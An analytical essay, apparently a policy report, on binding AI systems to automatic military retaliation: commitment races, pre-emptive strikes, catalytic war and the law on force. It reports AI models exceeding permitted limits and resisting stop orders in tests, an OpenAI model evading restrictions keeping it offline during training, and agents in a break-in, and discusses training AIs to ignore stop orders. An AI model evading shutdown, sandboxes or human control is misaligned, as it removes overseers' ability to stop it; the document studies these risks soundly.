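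People may also be slow to use a stop button that works. On 20 September a different OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An AI built to retaliate within minutes would have finished retaliating by then.

These results don't establish that a superintelligence would resist its operators. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, several leading commercial models complied almost every time when a signature check was available, and the worst results came from a fairly small open-weight model. So greater capability doesn't always bring more resistance, although GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted limits more often than its predecessor. However, the developers of the tested models wanted them to stop, while the developers of a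 bound AI would train it to keep going in the one situation where stopping it might matter most.

### Does building an AI against rivals make it more dangerous?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country benefits from racing to build AI that matches the best humans in every field. They reject the view of racing's supporters that each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, because racers give up some safety for speed, which creates dangers even for the winner, including a takeover by misaligned AI. They also think one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race.

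This argument applies to a retaliation AI only if a government builds it in a hurry. It could instead take twenty years and test the machine heavily, but a government that wanted one would probably be frightened of a rival, and so unlikely to wait that long.

Building an AI to act against rivals might make misalignment more likely even without any hurry. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that war games may reward an AI for harming its opponents. The designers also have to teach the AI to ignore sincere human instructions after an attack without teaching it to ignore them at other times. Military secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if this training went wrong.

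It may, however, be possible to teach an AI a narrow exception to obeying stop orders. Soldiers and police officers learn to use force under narrow rules, and few of them turn it on their own governments. Today's models also treat different kinds of stop order differently. Researchers could partly test this by training two copies of a model, one to retaliate against rivals and one to do ordinary work, and comparing how often each obeyed a stop order. If the retaliating copy obeyed less often even when no attack had occurred, the exception would have spread beyond retaliation.

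## Could the commitment lead to catastrophe even if it works as designed?

A bound AI could still help cause a catastrophe even if it never mistakes a fault for an attack, interprets its orders as its makers intended, and never turns on its own government. Its owner could use it to protect a conquest, or a rival could bind its own AI to conflicting demands. A frightened rival could attack before the system was ready, and a third country could stage an attack to start a war between two others.

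### Protecting a conquest

Deterrence depends on the same calculation whether it protects a victim or an aggressor. In the first section's example, an attacker who gains 5 and loses 20 if punished holds back when the chance of punishment is above 25%. Suppose a country seizes part of its neighbour, and another country would gain 5 by coming to the rescue but lose 20 if the invader punished it. The rescuer would also hold back when the chance of punishment is above 25%. An automatic system that raised that chance from 10% to 50% would deter the rescue, just as it would deter an attack on the invader's homeland.

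Russia's threat over Estonia in the British surveys was of this kind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that nuclear threats are usually a poor way to protect a conquest. If the target has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, carrying out the threat would be ruinous. Even if the target has no nuclear weapons, the attacker could face sanctions, military retaliation and lasting disgrace.

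The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz review, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. They think this is because hardly anyone believes a threat to launch a nuclear attack for the sake of conquest. If they are right, a commitment device would give would-be conquerors the credibility they have lacked.

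A defender of automatic retaliation can answer that it would help the rescuers too. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. An AI bound to defend Paris might have settled his doubts, and one bound to defend Estonia might have prevented the invasion. This is a good answer if the rescuers bind their AI before the invasion. If they do it afterwards, the two sides' AIs will have orders that can't both be carried out.

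Automated threats can also backfire. In the British experiments, members of the public who read an automated threat saw Russia as more threatening than those who read the ambiguous threat did. They were also more willing to raise military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. But an invader might accept a better-armed opponent in ten years if it could keep the territory now.

The makers could limit the AI to answering attacks on their own country. But an invader with such an AI could get around this limit by annexing the territory it had seized, so that any attempt to liberate that territory would count as an attack on the invader's own soil.

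### When both sides bind themselves

Game theorists would recognise the clash over Estonia as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In this version, each side can stay flexible or commit itself irrevocably to standing firm:

| | Country B stays flexible | Country B commits |
|---|---|---|
| Country A stays flexible | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
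| Country A commits | A gets 4, B gets 1 | −100 each |

Suppose neither side can see what the other has chosen, and A thinks there is a chance *r* that B has committed. On average:

- Committing is worth 4(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 4 − 104*r*.
- Staying flexible is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r* = 3 − 2*r*.

Committing is better only if 4 − 104*r* is greater than 3 − 2*r*, which requires *r* to be below 1 in 102. A country that can't see whether its rival has committed should therefore be very reluctant to commit, because it would gain 1 point if the rival is flexible and lose 101 if it isn't.

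The calculation changes once the commitments are visible. If B sees that A has already committed, B can only choose between payoffs of 1 and −100, so it yields and A gets 4. Each side therefore wants to commit first. This applies to an announced retaliation system, which is a visible commitment by design.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that the incentive to commit early could push advanced AIs into disastrous decisions. An agent that cares only about future consequences will give in to a credible threat, however unfair, and will make threats of its own if it expects them to work. Such agents would do better as a group if they all learned about the world and one another before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. Kokotajlo called these strong claims that he held weakly, and he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

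Two sides can each try to commit first and end up with incompatible commitments. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out. For illustration, if two countries each commit at a random moment in the same year and take a week to confirm the other's commitment, the chance that both commit before either knows is about 4%.

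They could try to avoid this by making each commitment lapse if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might refuse, because a rival who knew about the exception could exploit it by making a high demand. This is the off-switch problem again, since the other side has an incentive to trigger any way out of the commitment.

#### Different ideas of what is fair

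Two AIs could also come into conflict while trying only to resist bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

The definitions can differ even when two countries, A and B, are dividing just 10 units of something and B can't use more than 6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two shares, which gives each country 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each country the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for A and 6 for B, so A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75. If A's AI insists on 6.25 and B's insists on 5, their demands total 11.25 units, and each AI judges the other's demand to be bullying.

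Retaliation systems could differ in the same way over what counts as an attack. Suppose A's system counts the theft of military secrets as an attack and B's counts it as ordinary spying. If B steals some plans and both systems follow their instructions perfectly, A's will disable B's spy agency, and B's will respond to what it counts as an unprovoked attack.

#### Would a superintelligence avoid the race?

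One reply to Kokotajlo, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argues that there is little time pressure. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An AI only has to decide on its commitment before it looks at the other side's, and it can put off looking. It should then make a moderate demand and punish a conflicting one only in proportion to the conflict. In the reply's example, two sides dividing a pie each demand 51%. Each then destroys a little of the other's share as punishment, and both finish with 47%, far better than a war.

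The reply's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could still be better off giving in to an opponent that had bound itself without knowing the AI would give in, so hasty commitments could still win. The author now claims only that the method would stop a small clash from becoming a disaster. Governments would also find it hard to follow the advice not to look, since they spend heavily on finding out what their rivals are doing.

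Proportionate punishment also has a drawback, because a milder collision makes committing more tempting. If each side in the game of chicken lost 1 point in a collision instead of 100, a side would do better by committing blind whenever the chance that the other side had committed was below 1 in 3.

DiGiovanni suggests agreeing beforehand to fight less destructively. In one example, an AI demands an even split of control over a future superintelligence, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both AIs act as programmed, and the device goes off. They could instead keep the same demands but add a clause committing them to fight without the device if their demands conflict and both have the clause. Both would be better off, provided the prospect of a milder fight didn't lead them to demand more. A government that had hurriedly bound its AI to a fixed penalty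 might have ruled out such a clause.

The strongest reply to the worry about a commitment race is that two promises to retaliate don't have to conflict. If A will strike only if B attacks it, and B will strike only if A attacks it, both can commit without either striking. Chicken is the wrong model for that case, but it applies when the red lines cover something both sides claim, such as an island, a shipping lane or a satellite orbit. The first government to bind its AI would then have an incentive to draw its red line broadly, since the other side would have to yield.

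### Attacking before the system is finished

A rival that expects to face a finished retaliation system next year may prefer to act this year. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the point at which a first strike becomes worthwhile in a nuclear standoff:

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate. *V* is the prize if the strike succeeds, *D* is the harm the striker suffers if it fails, and *I* is the loss from launching it in either case. *V\** is the smallest prize that makes striking worthwhile. The striker compares the average result of striking, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, with zero, which is what it gets by waiting if waiting preserves the peace.

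The table uses illustrative values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*. The last column adds to Tan's formula the assumption that the rival loses 10 by waiting, perhaps because the owner of the finished system will use it for coercion. This subtracts 10 from the top of the fraction.

| Chance that a first strike succeeds | Smallest prize worth striking for, if waiting is safe | The same, if waiting costs 10 |
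|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 82 |
| 10% | 910 | 810 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The best argument for a system that guarantees retaliation is that it pushes π towards zero, which makes the prize needed to justify a strike enormous. But the prospect of the finished system makes the construction period more dangerous. During construction π may still be 90%, and a rival that also fears the finished system would then strike for a prize of little more than 1.

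The danger is greatest for the countries that would want the system most, those whose forces could be wiped out in a morning. Their rivals know how badly they need it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state with submarines hidden at sea already has a low π and could take its time building the system, but it hardly needs it.

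Showing a rival that the commitment is real could make matters worse, because inspections would also reveal how close the system was to completion. Tan finds a similar problem in the race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to succeeding. Near the end of the race, the side that is behind can see that it is about to lose and may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

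Tan's main result concerns that race, which a government would have to run before it had a superintelligence to bind. Suppose launching an AI costs 1, and there is a 50% chance that it is safe and wins the prize and a 50% chance that it causes a disaster costing every country 100. If no rival would launch, launching is worthwhile only for a prize above 102. But a country that expects its rival to launch anyway faces the same 50% chance of disaster whether it goes first or second, so the disaster doesn't affect its choice and it launches for any prize above 2. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". A bigger disaster raises only the upper figure, so it widens the region without deterring a country that expects its rival to launch.

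This depends on the rival being sure to launch. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the decision before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can hold if the expected disaster is worse than losing.

#### How likely is a pre-emptive attack?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight mainly because they hide their true strength and resolve or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A state about to become much stronger can promise to leave its rivals alone, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger.

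Commitment technology might help with this. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. Patell and Guest think that even a modest increase in a rival's confidence might keep it from starting a war. A government that bound its AI to retaliate could also bind it against aggression, although rivals would have to be able to verify both commitments.

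Most pre-emptive attacks would probably also fall well short of a nuclear strike. A country building a superintelligence is likely to have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally already, so a rival would more likely try sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Delaney's personal judgement, if China expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, there is about a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, which could mean anything from cyberattacks to missiles.

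Fear alone can cause a crisis. Fearon argues elsewhere that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might still be quick to fire if they wrongly believed a first strike was coming. Such mistakes are easier to make with AI because nobody can count it like missiles or measure its abilities accurately, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

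A government could build the system in secret, as the Soviet Union built Perimeter. This would remove a rival's reason to attack during construction, but the system would deter nobody until the government revealed it. The government would be safer revealing it only once it was finished, if it could keep the secret that long.

### Starting someone else's war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party deliberately starts. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could enable widespread deception, including by third parties, and make miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

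Automatic retaliation makes such a plot more attractive. Suppose country C would gain 5 from a war between A and B, but would lose 1 by staging an attack on A in B's name. If A's human leaders would retaliate only 10% of the time, C's expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would lose. If a machine would retaliate 90% of the time, C's expected gain rises to 4.5, which is more than enough to justify the plot.

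A's AI would retaliate only if it was sure enough that B was responsible, but that certainty is harder to reach if the threat succeeds in deterring B. Suppose that each year B has a 0.5% chance of attacking A, and C has a 0.05% chance of staging an attack that looks exactly like one by B. An apparent attack by B is then genuine 91% of the time, which just meets the standard worked out earlier for a penalty that does ten times as much harm to an innocent country as it does good against a guilty one. If the threat cuts B's chance of attacking to 0.1% and C's chance stays the same, an apparent attack by B is genuine only 67% of the time.

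An AI that took this into account would hold back, and B would have less to fear. An AI bound by a rule set before the threat took effect would retaliate, and one time in three it would hit an innocent country. B's own system would then correctly detect an unprovoked attack by A and respond, giving C the war it wanted even though neither system had malfunctioned.

The best protection is time to investigate. A week might be enough to expose C, and B would have every reason to help by opening its records. C would also be taking a serious risk, because two powerful countries would want to punish it if they found out. These points suggest that third-party plots would be rare. They also favour a slow system that listens to the accused, but a superintelligence would need some way to tell an innocent country's denial from a guilty one's.

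### Attacks that stay below the red line

Attackers can get around even a perfectly believable threat by keeping each attack just below the level that triggers retaliation. If the AI retaliates against any attack that does at least 10 units of damage, an enemy can do 9 units a month and cause 108 in a year without retaliation. Strategists call this salami-slicing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the same problem for threats against AI projects.

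Adding up the damage over a year would catch an enemy who attacks in small steps, but once the total is just below the threshold, even a trivial intrusion would trigger the full penalty. That intrusion might come from a careless contractor or from someone who wanted a war.

Delaney mainly answers that a threat can deter without a clear line. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably intrude more often if it were certain to get away with it. He adds that a state can show where its line is by responding mildly at first and then more strongly. Both answers rely on judgement during the crisis. Designers could imitate the ambiguity by having the AI respond at random, but a government would then have to accept that chance might start a war.

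Graded penalties look more promising. In the running example, a tenth of an attack would gain the attacker 0.5. A penalty of 2 would deter it whenever the chance of punishment was above 25%, the same threshold as for the full attack. The AI could answer each small attack with a small penalty, a policy that has little in common with a doomsday machine. But small attacks are often harder to trace, so it might be difficult to get the chance of punishment above 25%.

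A drastic threat may encourage small attacks. If both sides are confident that neither will risk a full-scale war, each can feel safer causing trouble below that level. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

### When the threat fails and the AI carries it out

No deterrent works every time, and a bound AI would carry out its full threat after a failure. Human leaders often wouldn't. Earlier sections assumed that automation might lower the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.3%, and raise the chance of retaliation from 10% to 90%. On those numbers:

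- With human leaders, the yearly chance of an attack followed by retaliation is 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%.
- With the automatic system, it is 0.3% × 90% = 0.27%.

Attacks fall by 40%, but full exchanges become more than five times as likely. To avoid any increase in exchanges, the system would have to cut the chance of an attack to about 0.056%, a ninefold reduction.

Whether the machine reduces average harm depends on how harmful the retaliation is compared with the attack. Let *a* be the harm done by an attack and *R* the further harm done by the retaliation and whatever follows from it. The average yearly harm is 0.005 × (*a* + 0.1*R*) with human leaders and 0.003 × (*a* + 0.9*R*) with the machine. The average is lower with the machine only if *a* is greater than 1.1*R*.

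So on these assumptions, the system is worth having only if the retaliation would do somewhat less harm than the attack. A government that ignored the enemy's losses could accept a more drastic penalty, but it would still have to count the harm from the enemy's response. Nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack that caused a week of power cuts would fail this test by a wide margin. Freezing the attacker's assets might pass it, if the attacker did not respond.

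A really terrifying threat might reduce attacks by far more than 40%, as defenders of the commitment can argue, but the attackers it failed to deter would be the desperate, the misinformed and those who wanted a war. The AI would impose the full penalty on them and everyone around them.

### What the long peace can show

The strongest case for relying on threats of mutual destruction is historical. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades and eventually could destroy each other, but they never fought a major war directly. Delaney notes that no nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Robert Rauchhaus's finding that nuclear-armed states are less likely to go to war, and Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley's finding that crises involving such states are more likely to end without violence.

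The evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller questioned findings of this kind with methods that Schwartz and Horowitz consider arguably more appropriate. Trade, alliances, memories of two world wars and luck may all have contributed to the peace. The record is also short. Two hostile powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between them is statistically consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 4%.

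Even if nuclear weapons kept the peace, they did so while people controlled them. Leaders could back down, and officers could disbelieve their screens. No government is known to have given up human discretion over its whole nuclear force. The finding that crises tend to end without violence is evidence of restraint during a crisis. An irrevocable system would prevent that restraint once someone crossed its red line.

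Automation would add the most credibility to the threats that people find hardest to believe, such as those meant to defend allies, deter lesser attacks or protect a conquest. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats have worked outside self-defence, so the long peace offers little reason to think that automating such threats would be safe.

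## What do laws, agreements and military policies allow?

No treaty that binds a nuclear-armed state forbids it to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Most of these states have promised to keep people in charge of the decision, but those promises are policies that a later government could withdraw. Binding law much older than AI governs when one state may strike another, including in retaliation, and it would apply to a strike ordered by an AI just as it does to one ordered by a general.

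### Promises about nuclear weapons

The table takes the wording of official positions from *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The wording of India's position comes from The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

| Country | Wording | Where it appears |
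|---|---|---|
| United States | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report on the same treaty, 2026 |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Arms control white paper, November 2025 |
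| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 |
| India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement to a UN committee, October 2026 |
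| Pakistan | Supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN |

The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

A public promise can occasionally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the ruling depended on whether France had meant to be bound, and a sentence in a strategy paper is poor evidence of that intention.

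The best-known commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, and he considered that a win by the standards of American arms control diplomacy with China.

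Whether a dead hand is allowed depends on the exact wording. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, the system would authorise a response that the president had chosen in advance. A lawyer could argue that this is consistent with the 2024 sentence because a human still made the decision. The American promise is harder to get around, since it also requires a person for "informing and executing" the decision. An AI that judged for itself whether missiles were coming would be informing the decision without a person involved. Russia's wording probably allows Perimeter, which leaves the launch to officers in a bunker.

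A superintelligence that launched nuclear weapons on its own judgement would contradict every promise in the table on any natural reading, but none of the promises rules out AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise leaders. Chris McGuire, another former official who spoke to ChinaTalk, called it "profoundly wrong" to read the American policy as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. He wanted AI in early warning and thought that only the decision to use the weapons had to stay with the president. He recalled that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States say so publicly, people from the Defense Department found the idea weird because they couldn't see why anyone would do otherwise.

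In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section contains no ban, penalty or limit on spending. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

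Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills in June 2026, one on human responsibility in military AI and one on protecting soldiers' skills. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons."

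The General Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The text uses the word "demands", but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained.

States that had promised human control could still have had reasons not to vote for the resolution. It covers far more than the launch decision, since command and communications systems include radar links, message checking and much else. It also puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, and the United States had a broader objection to that kind of process. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it opposed a companion resolution, on military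 AI in general, as a step towards centralised global control of a critical technology. The companion passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the five against. A vote against either text is therefore weak evidence that a government wants machines to launch its missiles.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A consensus could have carried more weight than the American and Russian promises in the table, because the treaty binds five of the nuclear-armed states and nearly every other country. Those promises come from reports written for the conference, and each is one government's account of its own policy.

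On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The treaty binds only countries that have joined it. All nine countries that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

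### What came of the US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind.

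In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had established their AI dialogue and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." He was describing plans for the talks and announced no rules that either side had accepted.

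President Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 sentence because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. If both governments kept to it, it would rule out automatic retaliation with conventional missiles and perhaps with a large cyberattack.

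It is also less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control." Neither "major" nor "involved" has an agreed meaning, so a president who switched on a retaliation system would arguably be involved in anything it did months later.

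On the day of that meeting, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

The incident channel may be the most useful result. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim learned whose agents were responsible only because OpenAI got in touch. A government whose AI had escaped could use the channel to tell the other side before it retaliated. But the warning would help only if someone who received it could stop the retaliation. A hostile government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

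### Other weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. A commander who decides where and when to switch on a weapon may satisfy the directive, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

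The 2023 text also requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Some defensive weapons that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision are exempt from review.

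These conditions would be hard for a bound AI to meet. A commitment meant to outlast the government has no obvious end date, and there may be nobody left to ask for instructions. Realistic testing would be difficult because, as described earlier, there are few real attacks and serious false alarms to draw on. Still, a defence secretary could waive or rewrite the directive, since it is department policy and not a statute. The department is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

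No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Government experts have been discussing one in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their latest mandate was to agree on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. They work by consensus, so one state can block agreement. Even if they agree, governments would still have to turn the elements into a treaty. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest.

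The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, but they don't bind states. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a 2025 committee vote, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 in favour in another such vote.

### When may a state use force in return?

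The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The main exception is Article 51, which preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that the response must be necessary and proportionate. A state that acts in self-defence must also report its actions to the Security Council.

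The requirement that self-defence be necessary is the biggest legal obstacle to a machine built to punish attackers. Self-defence allows a state to stop an attack or drive it back. Once the attack is over, a strike meant only to punish the attacker is a reprisal. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states have a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force, and most lawyers accept this as a statement of existing law. The standard form of deterrence by punishment therefore threatens retaliation that would often be illegal.

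Governments have stretched the rule on self-defence. In June 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters, about two months after a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. The United States called the strike self-defence, arguing that it would discourage further attacks. If that argument is valid, nearly any retaliation can count as self-defence.

In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that threatening force is illegal in any circumstances where using it would be. A threat to protect a conquest, like Russia's in the British surveys, is therefore illegal whether a person or a computer would carry it out. The Court couldn't decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake.

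A case between Iran and the United States shows how much proof a court can require of who carried out an attack. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 an American frigate struck a mine, and four days later American forces attacked more platforms and several Iranian ships. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that neither response was lawful self-defence. The United States hadn't proved that Iran fired the missile, and the evidence that Iran had laid the mine was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive." The Court also found the second operation disproportionate, because the mine had damaged only one ship, which didn't sink, and killed no one.

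An AI programmed to act at 91% confidence, as in the earlier example, might have counted "highly suggestive" evidence as enough. The Court ruled 11 years after Iran brought the case.

### Penalties short of force

A state that suffers a lesser wrong may take countermeasures, acts that would normally break its obligations to the wrongdoer, such as suspending a treaty or disrupting a server. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. Courts and governments generally treat most of them as existing law, although they aren't a treaty.

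Suppose country A finds that someone has broken into its tax records and suspects country B. Under these rules, A would go through roughly the following steps:

1. Establish that B is legally responsible. If A is wrong, its own countermeasure is an illegal act against an innocent country.
2. Call on B to stop and make amends, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. A may act first if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
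3. Choose a response that involves no force, is in proportion to the injury and is reversible as far as possible.
4. End it once B has stopped and made amends.

The requirement to give notice before responding is disputed for cyberattacks. The British government said in 2018 that it didn't accept that a state must always give notice first, since this might expose secret abilities or let the other side prepare. The requirement to establish that another state is responsible for the attack is harder to avoid. A state is responsible for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for every hacker on its territory. Even when it isn't responsible for a hacker's actions, it might have broken a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, although governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer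 networks.

Countermeasures must also aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish it. They may continue after the break-in ends if B refuses to pay for the damage. But an AI told to keep B's ports offline for a year, whatever B did, would be acting unlawfully once B had paid.

### Civilians

During a war, further rules limit whom a state may attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids reprisals against civilians, so a state whose city is bombed may not bomb a city in return. The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A state using a weapon that nobody can recall might therefore break the law if either became clear after launch, unless the AI could call off the attack itself.

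These rules have exceptions. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules don't apply to nuclear weapons. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it also reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid. Britain can take these measures only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning, and they require "a decision taken at the highest level of government." This exception wouldn't cover an automatic system, which would retaliate without such a decision.

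### What could designers settle in advance?

Some of these rules would be easy to build into a retaliation system, and others depend on facts that don't exist until an attack.

| Rule | Could designers satisfy it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| No reprisals against civilians | Largely, by leaving such targets out |
| No force in countermeasures | Yes, by giving the system no way to use force |
| Notice, and a report to the Security Council | Yes, although an offer to negotiate means little if nobody can halt the penalty |
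| The attack must be grave enough to allow force | Only for clear cases, such as a nuclear explosion |
| The right state must be responsible | No |
| Force must be necessary | No |
| The response must be proportionate | No, although a cap on the penalty would help |
| The response must end when its justification does | Only if the AI can recognise that moment and is free to stop |

A capable AI might judge all of these at the time of the attack, perhaps better than a frightened cabinet. No general rule of international law clearly requires a human to make the judgement, so the law restricts automation less than critics of autonomous weapons would like. But Russia, for one, holds that a human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force.

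The necessity rule leaves little room for binding an AI to retaliate, because it requires a state to ask after an attack whether force would still achieve anything, and to hold back if it wouldn't. A calm president would do the same, and the commitment to retaliate exists to prevent that restraint. An AI that obeyed the rule would be lawful, but an attacker could hope to escape retaliation by finishing the attack quickly.

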